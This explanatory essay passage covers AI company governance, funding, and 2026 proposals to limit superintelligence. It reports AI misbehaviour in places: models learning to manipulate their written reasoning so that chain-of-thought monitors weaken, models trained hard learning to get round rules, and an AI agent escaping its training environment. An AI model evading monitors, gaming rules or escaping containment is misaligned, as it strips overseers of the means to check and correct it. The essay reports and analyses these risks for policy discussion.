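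Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to represent people with no financial stake in the company. It has five seats for trustees who have no such stake themselves, and it elects a majority of the board. In October the trustees were the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

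*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence Claude mainly by choosing the people who supervise its makers. In early October, shortly before the listing, the trust had filled only three of the four seats it controlled on the seven-seat board, which left the board split three to three. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive breaks ties, so Amodei could have settled any dispute with the trust's directors. The agreement that governs the trust is not public.

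Anthropic's structure protects the founders' judgment from shareholders much better than it protects the public from the founders. If investors wanted to release a model early and the founders thought it unsafe, the founders would win any shareholder vote. If the founders wanted to release it and the trust's directors objected, a full board could overrule Amodei or dismiss him, and the founders could not use their special share to remove the trust's directors. But Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, and both groups own stock that might rise after a successful release. In November 2023, OpenAI's board found that its legal powers were of little use once the staff sided with Altman.

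This balance should change over time, because the founders' share expires once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days, while the trust's power has no end date.

Selling shares to the public also made it easier for outsiders to sue Anthropic over its public purpose. Shareholders normally need at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares to bring such a suit, which for Anthropic would be about $28 billion worth at the offering price. If the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough. A pension fund or a rich critic could easily buy that much, but the law gives directors so much freedom in balancing the public purpose against profit that few such suits would succeed.

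### Did money displace the ideals?

Defenders of these changes usually argue that no charity could have paid for frontier AI, and the figures support them. Donors gave OpenAI less than $135 million while it was a pure nonprofit, and Anthropic raised about 600 times as much in one share sale. The Gates Foundation, one of the world's richest charities, spends around $9 billion a year. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz put the company's total computing commitments at about $800 billion.

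Anthropic could not have signed such enormous leases without wealthy backers, but up to 2026 it had depended at least as much on product sales as on investment. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it, so it had reached the frontier on about $10 billion of their money. Customers had covered most of the rest of the cost.

OpenAI's need for capital explains why it took investors, but explains less well why it stopped capping their returns, since Microsoft had invested $13 billion under the cap, with the Charter in force. Later investors were less willing to accept those terms. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could have cut a planned investment of up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI might have found other money on worse terms, but it would have been competing with companies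 that did not cap investors' returns.

A need for capital doesn't explain Google's decision to drop its ban on AI for weapons. Its parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 and could have kept the ban without anyone's permission.

The argument also depends on the assumption that each company had to be at the frontier, which OpenAI wrote into its Charter and Anthropic's founders shared. A charity could have studied the safety of other companies' models for a small fraction of the cost. Much of the expense comes from the race, since each company needs more computing power mainly because the others are buying it.

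A second defence is that some promises rested on predictions that turned out wrong. This defence works for GPT-2 and fairly well for the profit cap, which OpenAI designed for a world with one dominant project. It fails for the stop-and-assist clause, because the race OpenAI feared in 2018 arrived more or less as predicted.

Greed also explains only part of what happened. In February 2026 Anthropic refused terms that the Pentagon wanted, at serious risk to its business, and in the same month it gave up its general promise to pause. The difference is that Anthropic could still build the most capable models if it lost government contracts, but not if it paused for long.

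## Sharing superintelligence, then limiting it, June to December 2026

On 8 June 2026, the day OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". By the end of November, Altman wanted every frontier AI company to accept limits on how intelligent its systems could become. Voters disliked AI and OpenAI was trying to raise money, so the company had good reasons to reassure people rather than warn them. Its warnings therefore help test the theory that executives say whatever serves their companies.

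### Superintelligence in everybody's hands

Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compared AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. Electricity gave people light after dark, refrigerators and news from far away, though it didn't transform every household overnight. OpenAI's three goals were to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth while sharing the gains, and to give everyone a personal AGI to use however they chose. Altman and Pachocki thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They did not want to automate everything, which they said would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They saw deciding what was worth doing as people's lasting role.

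They also thought that sharing AI would make the world safer. They wrote that concentrated power makes societies fragile, while widely shared power lets more people help build defences. They compared AI to cars, which became broadly beneficial only after societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. In April, Altman had similarly written in OpenAI's new principles that either a few people or many could hold power in the future.

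Mark Zuckerberg took up the theme in an article in July and a 6,500-word essay in August. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he called individual empowerment the source of prosperity, invention the main purpose of superintelligence, and a balance of power the foundation of safety. He wrote that everyone would have an agent working day and night on their health, money and career, and a tutor with a doctorate in every subject. He predicted that people would start many more businesses and that employment would rise over time.

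Zuckerberg argued that people have never agreed on what makes a good life, so neither a superintelligence nor a small group of experts should choose one for them. He also asked why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. His competitors usually answer that somebody less careful would build it anyway.

Altman made similar remarks in an August podcast interview, which SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said, and he worried that a handful of companies or people might control AI instead. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that people took this as a reference to Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In October, Altman argued against building a single superintelligence.

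### Whether many powerful people would check one another

The argument for sharing starts from the premise that nobody should be trusted with the only superintelligence. If millions of people have similarly powerful systems, anyone who uses one to harm others will face opponents with equal abilities. More people will also be looking for dangers and inventing protections. OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way in 2015, hoping that many similar systems would keep any single bad actor in check.

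The argument is partly right, as Zuckerberg's example of a superintelligent lawyer for everyone shows. Suppose a tenant wants a deposit back from a landlord who owns 10,000 flats. Today the landlord has a law firm, while the tenant has to look up the law online in their free time. If both had equally brilliant lawyers, the landlord would lose most of that advantage. Landlords might even stop keeping deposits unfairly, because they would expect tenants to sue and win.

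That outcome also depends on a court, where a judge applies the same rules to both sides and can order the landlord to pay. If millions of people started suing each other, the courts would need far more judges or would have to let AI decide cases.

The two lawyers might not be equal either. Zuckerberg promised a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. He wrote that the auction would guarantee the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively value most. But an auction measures value by what people will pay, and the landlord can spread the cost of a winning argument over 10,000 flats. The landlord's lawyer would therefore be able to think about the case for much longer than the tenant's, even though both would be brilliant.

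Some dangers have no equivalent of a judge, and some technologies favour the attacker. Suppose one person in a million would use superintelligence to attempt a mass killing. Among eight billion people, that is 8,000 attempts, and defenders who stopped 99.9% of them would still fail eight times. The balance between attackers and defenders differs by field. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to all its customers, so shared AI may help defenders there at least as much as attackers. A new pathogen is much harder to counter, because people have to develop, manufacture and distribute a treatment while the disease spreads.

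Meta would also own and run the tenant's AI lawyer, and quite possibly the landlord's, and it could change what either was allowed to do. A user who wanted to sue Meta would need a lawyer that Meta didn't control. Zuckerberg promised privacy similar to WhatsApp's encryption, which would stop Meta from reading a user's secrets but not from redesigning the agent. Giving people the models to run themselves would solve this problem but make attacks harder to prevent, because a company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

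The argument for sharing is therefore a much stronger case against any single company or government controlling superintelligence than for giving it to everyone without limits. Altman and Pachocki seem to have recognised this in June, when they called in the same plan for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work and society's defences needed time to catch up.

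### The July staff call and "An Alien Mind"

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a request to the American government, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,171 signatures, they asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented this as a call to slow down, but the request was more modest. Someone could sign it while believing that the current pace was fine, as long as they wanted the world to be able to change it.

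The signatories reasoned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to coordinate a slowdown. They thought AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results.

Senior people signed, including Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, who was by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Schulman added that the companies should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

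On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's internal results led him to strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted those standards to be mandatory and suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

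His most useful evidence was about monitoring. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI rewards a model for good results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide a bad intention there. Researchers can then read the reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki said OpenAI could rely on this method less and less, for three reasons:

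- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise.
- They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- They are becoming much more capable without writing any reasoning down.

The admission that the company's main way of checking its models was getting worse is stronger evidence of real concern than a general remark about danger, because a company trying to reassure customers would be unlikely to volunteer it. Pachocki did hope that new methods could reverse some of the decline.

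He also gave the best argument for continuing, which was that AI was becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, so people would need powerful, trustworthy AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents and invent new protections. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

OpenAI was meanwhile focusing its research on recursive self-improvement, which Pachocki was warning about. He wrote that he saw no other way for the company to stay at the frontier. In another post that week, which Fortune (2026) reported alongside his essay, OpenAI said that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August. Several teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers, because AI agents now did much of that troubleshooting. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had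 needed human help at least once.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called the essay an excellent warning. He concluded from it, among other points, that developers can steer their research and had so far mostly steered it towards recursive self-improvement. Pachocki argued in defence that a laboratory that fell behind would lose its influence. OpenAI had used that reasoning since its Charter, and every competitor can use it too.

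### New York and Washington

Altman and Amodei both addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman called for global standards and said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. He presumably meant that developers should keep reducing the risk. Taken literally, his statement would rule out almost any new frontier model, because nobody can show that the risk is zero.

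The speeches were awkward for the White House. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that Donald Trump said the United States "rejects" global governance of AI, and Swartz (2026), in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, described the executives as directly at odds with him. The day before the speeches, Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted America to lead the work on technical standards, which softened the disagreement.

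Trump's own policy had changed since 2025. An order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). On 29 September, he signed another order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies would instead use "Super Intelligence" or "SI", and technology executives had signed a separate accord after a White House summit, Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The new name makes any later talk of limiting superintelligence harder to follow, because in federal documents the word now covers ordinary AI as well.

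Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that would include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The director of national intelligence would lead it (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), which suggests that the White House saw the subject largely as a matter of national security. Officials were now watching companies more closely, but the June order asked for the companies' cooperation and did not require licences like those Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

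### Measuring intelligence by prediction

Limiting AI requires a way to measure it, and Pachocki (2026) proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a very large amount of text. Perplexity measures how badly the trained model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower score is better.

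To calculate log-perplexity, which engineers also call the loss, you take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms and drop the minus sign. If a test has four tokens and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, its log-perplexity, using natural logarithms, is (0.69 + 0.69 + 1.39 + 1.39) / 4, or 1.04. A better model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/2 has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

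These invented scores are close to the real ones. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019 and, from GPT-3.5 onwards, tested its models on internal code that it kept out of training. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), an article in Chinese, lists what Pachocki associated with each level.

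| System | Log-perplexity | Constant probability that would give this score | What Pachocki associated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful chains of thought |
| Later models | About 0.76 | 47% | One hard mathematical problem solved after another |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Abilities nobody can yet foresee |

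Each of these small steps came with a large change in what the models could do. Pachocki valued the measure because it tracks a model's general ability to learn from data rather than its success at any one task. The measure is also relevant to the problem he described in September. Pretraining produces the part of a model's intelligence that it can use without writing down its reasoning, so OpenAI's monitors have the most trouble detecting that part.

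He proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

Publishing the scores put OpenAI at a disadvantage by giving competitors a clearer picture of its progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for publishing them anyway. He also quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and frequent critic of the company, who said OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic. If OpenAI had wanted only to look responsible, it could have proposed shared limits and kept its scores secret.

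### The proposal of 30 November

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that human empowerment was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their two principles, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

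In 2023 Altman and Brockman had suggested limiting how much AI could improve each year, mainly to give safety work time to keep up. Now they argued that good safety work might not be enough, because people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. Seventeen months earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman had hoped that humanity would pass through superintelligence uneventfully.

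The limits also complicate the promise of a personal AGI for everyone, though they don't contradict it, since everyone could share systems up to the agreed level. But if all the leading companies agreed to hold back their best products, that would reduce the competition that Altman and Brockman praised in the same essay for preventing a concentration of power. Such an agreement could also break American antitrust law unless the government approved it.

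Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say in their proposal where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to companies that didn't.

OpenAI named no figure for the first threshold and wrote only that it should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. A reader of Pachocki's post might guess that it belongs just above 0.70, where he expected the next surprises. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh on a first draft, but a limit without a number can't stop anyone, because a company that wants to pass it will always be inclined to think its safeguards are good enough.

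Each company tests its models on its own private code, so their scores are not comparable even if both are honest. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic also divides each word into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. If OpenAI's system divides the passage into 100 tokens, its model scores 0.91 per token, the same as GPT-4. If Anthropic's divides it into 130, its model scores 0.70 and appears close to gaining unforeseeable abilities.

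Dividing the total by the number of letters instead of tokens would fix this, as long as everyone used the same passage. But if the passage were public, companies could train on it, by accident or on purpose. An independent party would have to keep the passage secret and run the tests, so even the measurement would require an outside checker, which the proposal doesn't include.

An agreement without a penalty would probably last only until one company broke it, because its rivals would then have little reason to stay within the limits. Anthropic had already written exceptions into its safety policy that let it carry on when competitors do.

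The earlier statements of 2026 had been vaguer about the limit but clearer about who would enforce it.

| Statement | What it asked for | Who would run or enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Pachocki, 8 June | The ability to slow frontier development when needed | An international organisation |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | Tools to pace automated AI development | An international effort with American support |
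| Pachocki, 6 September | Mandatory safety standards for continued development | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies |
| Pachocki, 22 November | Common limits based on perplexity and other measures | Not named |
| OpenAI, 30 November | Limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people | Not named |

OpenAI may have left enforcement for later because it wanted its rivals to agree on the principle first. But in 2023 Altman and Brockman had proposed an international inspectorate at the outset, and they did not repeat that proposal this time.

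### Anthropic's answer

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. The Rupture Brief reported that he published the company's curve of scores and agreed that outsiders could not compare it with OpenAI's. He objected mainly that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. "That may be a more dangerous path," Anthropic warned in its post.

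A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o1, as equals. They have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal index of capability scores GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5. The whole difference came from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so Kaplan was partly arguing against a cruder proposal than the one Pachocki made. They disagree more fundamentally about which kind of intelligence is more dangerous. People can at least try to read the reasoning that a model learns to write during reinforcement learning, while pretraining improves abilities that leave no such record. But a model trained hard to succeed at difficult tasks may learn to get round the rules, as Pachocki described in September.

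Perplexity can also rank models differently from a count of correct predictions. For example, a cautious model that gives every correct token a probability of 51% always guesses right and has a log-perplexity of 0.67. A bolder model that gives three correct tokens 99% but the fourth only 20%, and so guesses that one wrong, has a log-perplexity of 0.41, where lower is better. Any serious limit would need several measures, which would give companies more to argue about.

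Unlike OpenAI's two November essays, Kaplan's post included a role for outside evaluators working inside the companies. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published three days later, Pachocki repeated that "we must establish a stopping point".

### What the pauses cost

In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an AI agent had got out of its training environment. On 30 November it said the decision had come "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported. OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that it was also slowing releases.

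A pause is much better evidence than an essay that a company cares about safety, because a company that stops training gives its rivals time to catch up. OpenAI was also seeking funding that September, and investors might have disliked the news. But a security failure gives even a company indifferent to safety good reasons to stop, such as protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's leaders would put safety ahead of their competitive position. If such leaders would pause after an incident with probability 0.9, and leaders who cared only about the business would do so with probability 0.6, seeing a pause should raise the observer's estimate only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the business-minded leaders would pause with probability 0.1, the estimate should rise to 90%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that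 a pause is weaker evidence of the leaders' priorities when the incident leaves OpenAI little choice.

The size of the cost is also uncertain, because the only estimate comes from OpenAI. The pause applied to training and testing, so OpenAI could still sell its existing models. Its automated research was also setting records around the time of the August slowdown, so some progress continued despite less training of the largest models.

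Anthropic's delay is slightly better evidence. Hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and was not responding to any particular incident. Amodei also called for a "speed limit" on AI. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. After its record share sale 12 days earlier, the company could afford the delay better than most, although investors who had just bought shares were unlikely to welcome it.

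### Why OpenAI began to warn

Landymore thought Altman's fears belonged in a satirical newspaper, since Altman ran one of the companies that could slow AI down. This criticism is partly fair. OpenAI could stop its own work, but it could not stop Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer, and its proposal covered all of them. Someone could ask for a common limit because they sincerely feared a race, or because they wanted credit for caution and expected the others to refuse.

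New evidence explains the timing well. During 2026, OpenAI saw its models solve problems its researchers had thought about for years, found that its monitoring was becoming less reliable, and had a serious security failure. People at other companies reached similar conclusions. Amodei called for a speed limit, and Stephanie Chan, one of the July signatories, noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also supported the ability to slow down. Zuckerberg is the exception. Although Meta was also building superintelligence, he complained in an August essay that the industry's talk was full of doom.

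Staff pressure probably mattered less than the number of signatures suggests. Seven weeks before the July statement, Altman and Pachocki had already publicly asked for the ability to slow down, and Pachocki then signed the statement. The signatures may still have made it easier for OpenAI to act on the idea, by showing that many of the people it needed to keep would support a slower pace.

Altman's speech in New York contradicted the president, so pressure from the American government is a poor explanation for it. That pressure explains OpenAI's wording in November a little better. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, he said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China's account said AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America (2026) reported that Bessent described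 an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put it in a written statement. OpenAI's title at the end of the month was very similar. But in August Altman had already talked about people controlling the future, and Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* reported nearly the same words from him in early November. The talks made an international limit seem more achievable and may have encouraged him to propose one, but they did not give him the idea.

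The advantage over rivals is harder to dismiss. 苏 reported that sceptics thought OpenAI wanted shared limits to buy time. Suppose one company has a log-perplexity of 0.74 and another has 0.78, both lower it by 0.02 every three months, and the limit is 0.70. The leader has to stop after six months, and the other company draws level six months later, when it would otherwise still have been behind. The two would then compete on price, products and number of customers, where OpenAI was strong because so many people already used ChatGPT.

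This motive depends on OpenAI being behind or expecting to be. Outsiders can't tell whether it was behind, because its scores are not comparable with Anthropic's. If OpenAI was ahead, the limit would hurt it most. In either case, naming a number that suited OpenAI would have made the limit easier to use against a rival, and OpenAI did not do that.

Altman's most persuasive statement came in an interview that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released on 6 December. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". He still expected marvels, including nanobots, a space elevator and an end to the common cold. But he was not very confident that a company could start full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong for people, so he wanted limits on how fast and how far the process could go.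 He thought these limits mattered more than giving everyone access to a new model before its developer used it for automated research, which sounds like a criticism of Anthropic's waiting period. He said the limits need not last forever, because people would get smarter too.

Altman described himself as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had found this conclusion hard to accept. He was speaking to Ben Horowitz, who had helped fund a political network that wanted light regulation. Fourteen months earlier, the two had agreed that AGI would not bring the singularity. Altman's choice of subject suggests that he did not tailor every message to his audience.

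OpenAI's political spending had not changed to match the essay's call for limits. Brockman co-signed the essay but was also one of the largest donors to the Leading the Future network. He could consistently do both if he wants one strict international rule for superintelligence and few rules for everything else. He could show that this is his view by asking the network to support candidates who would put a capability threshold into law.
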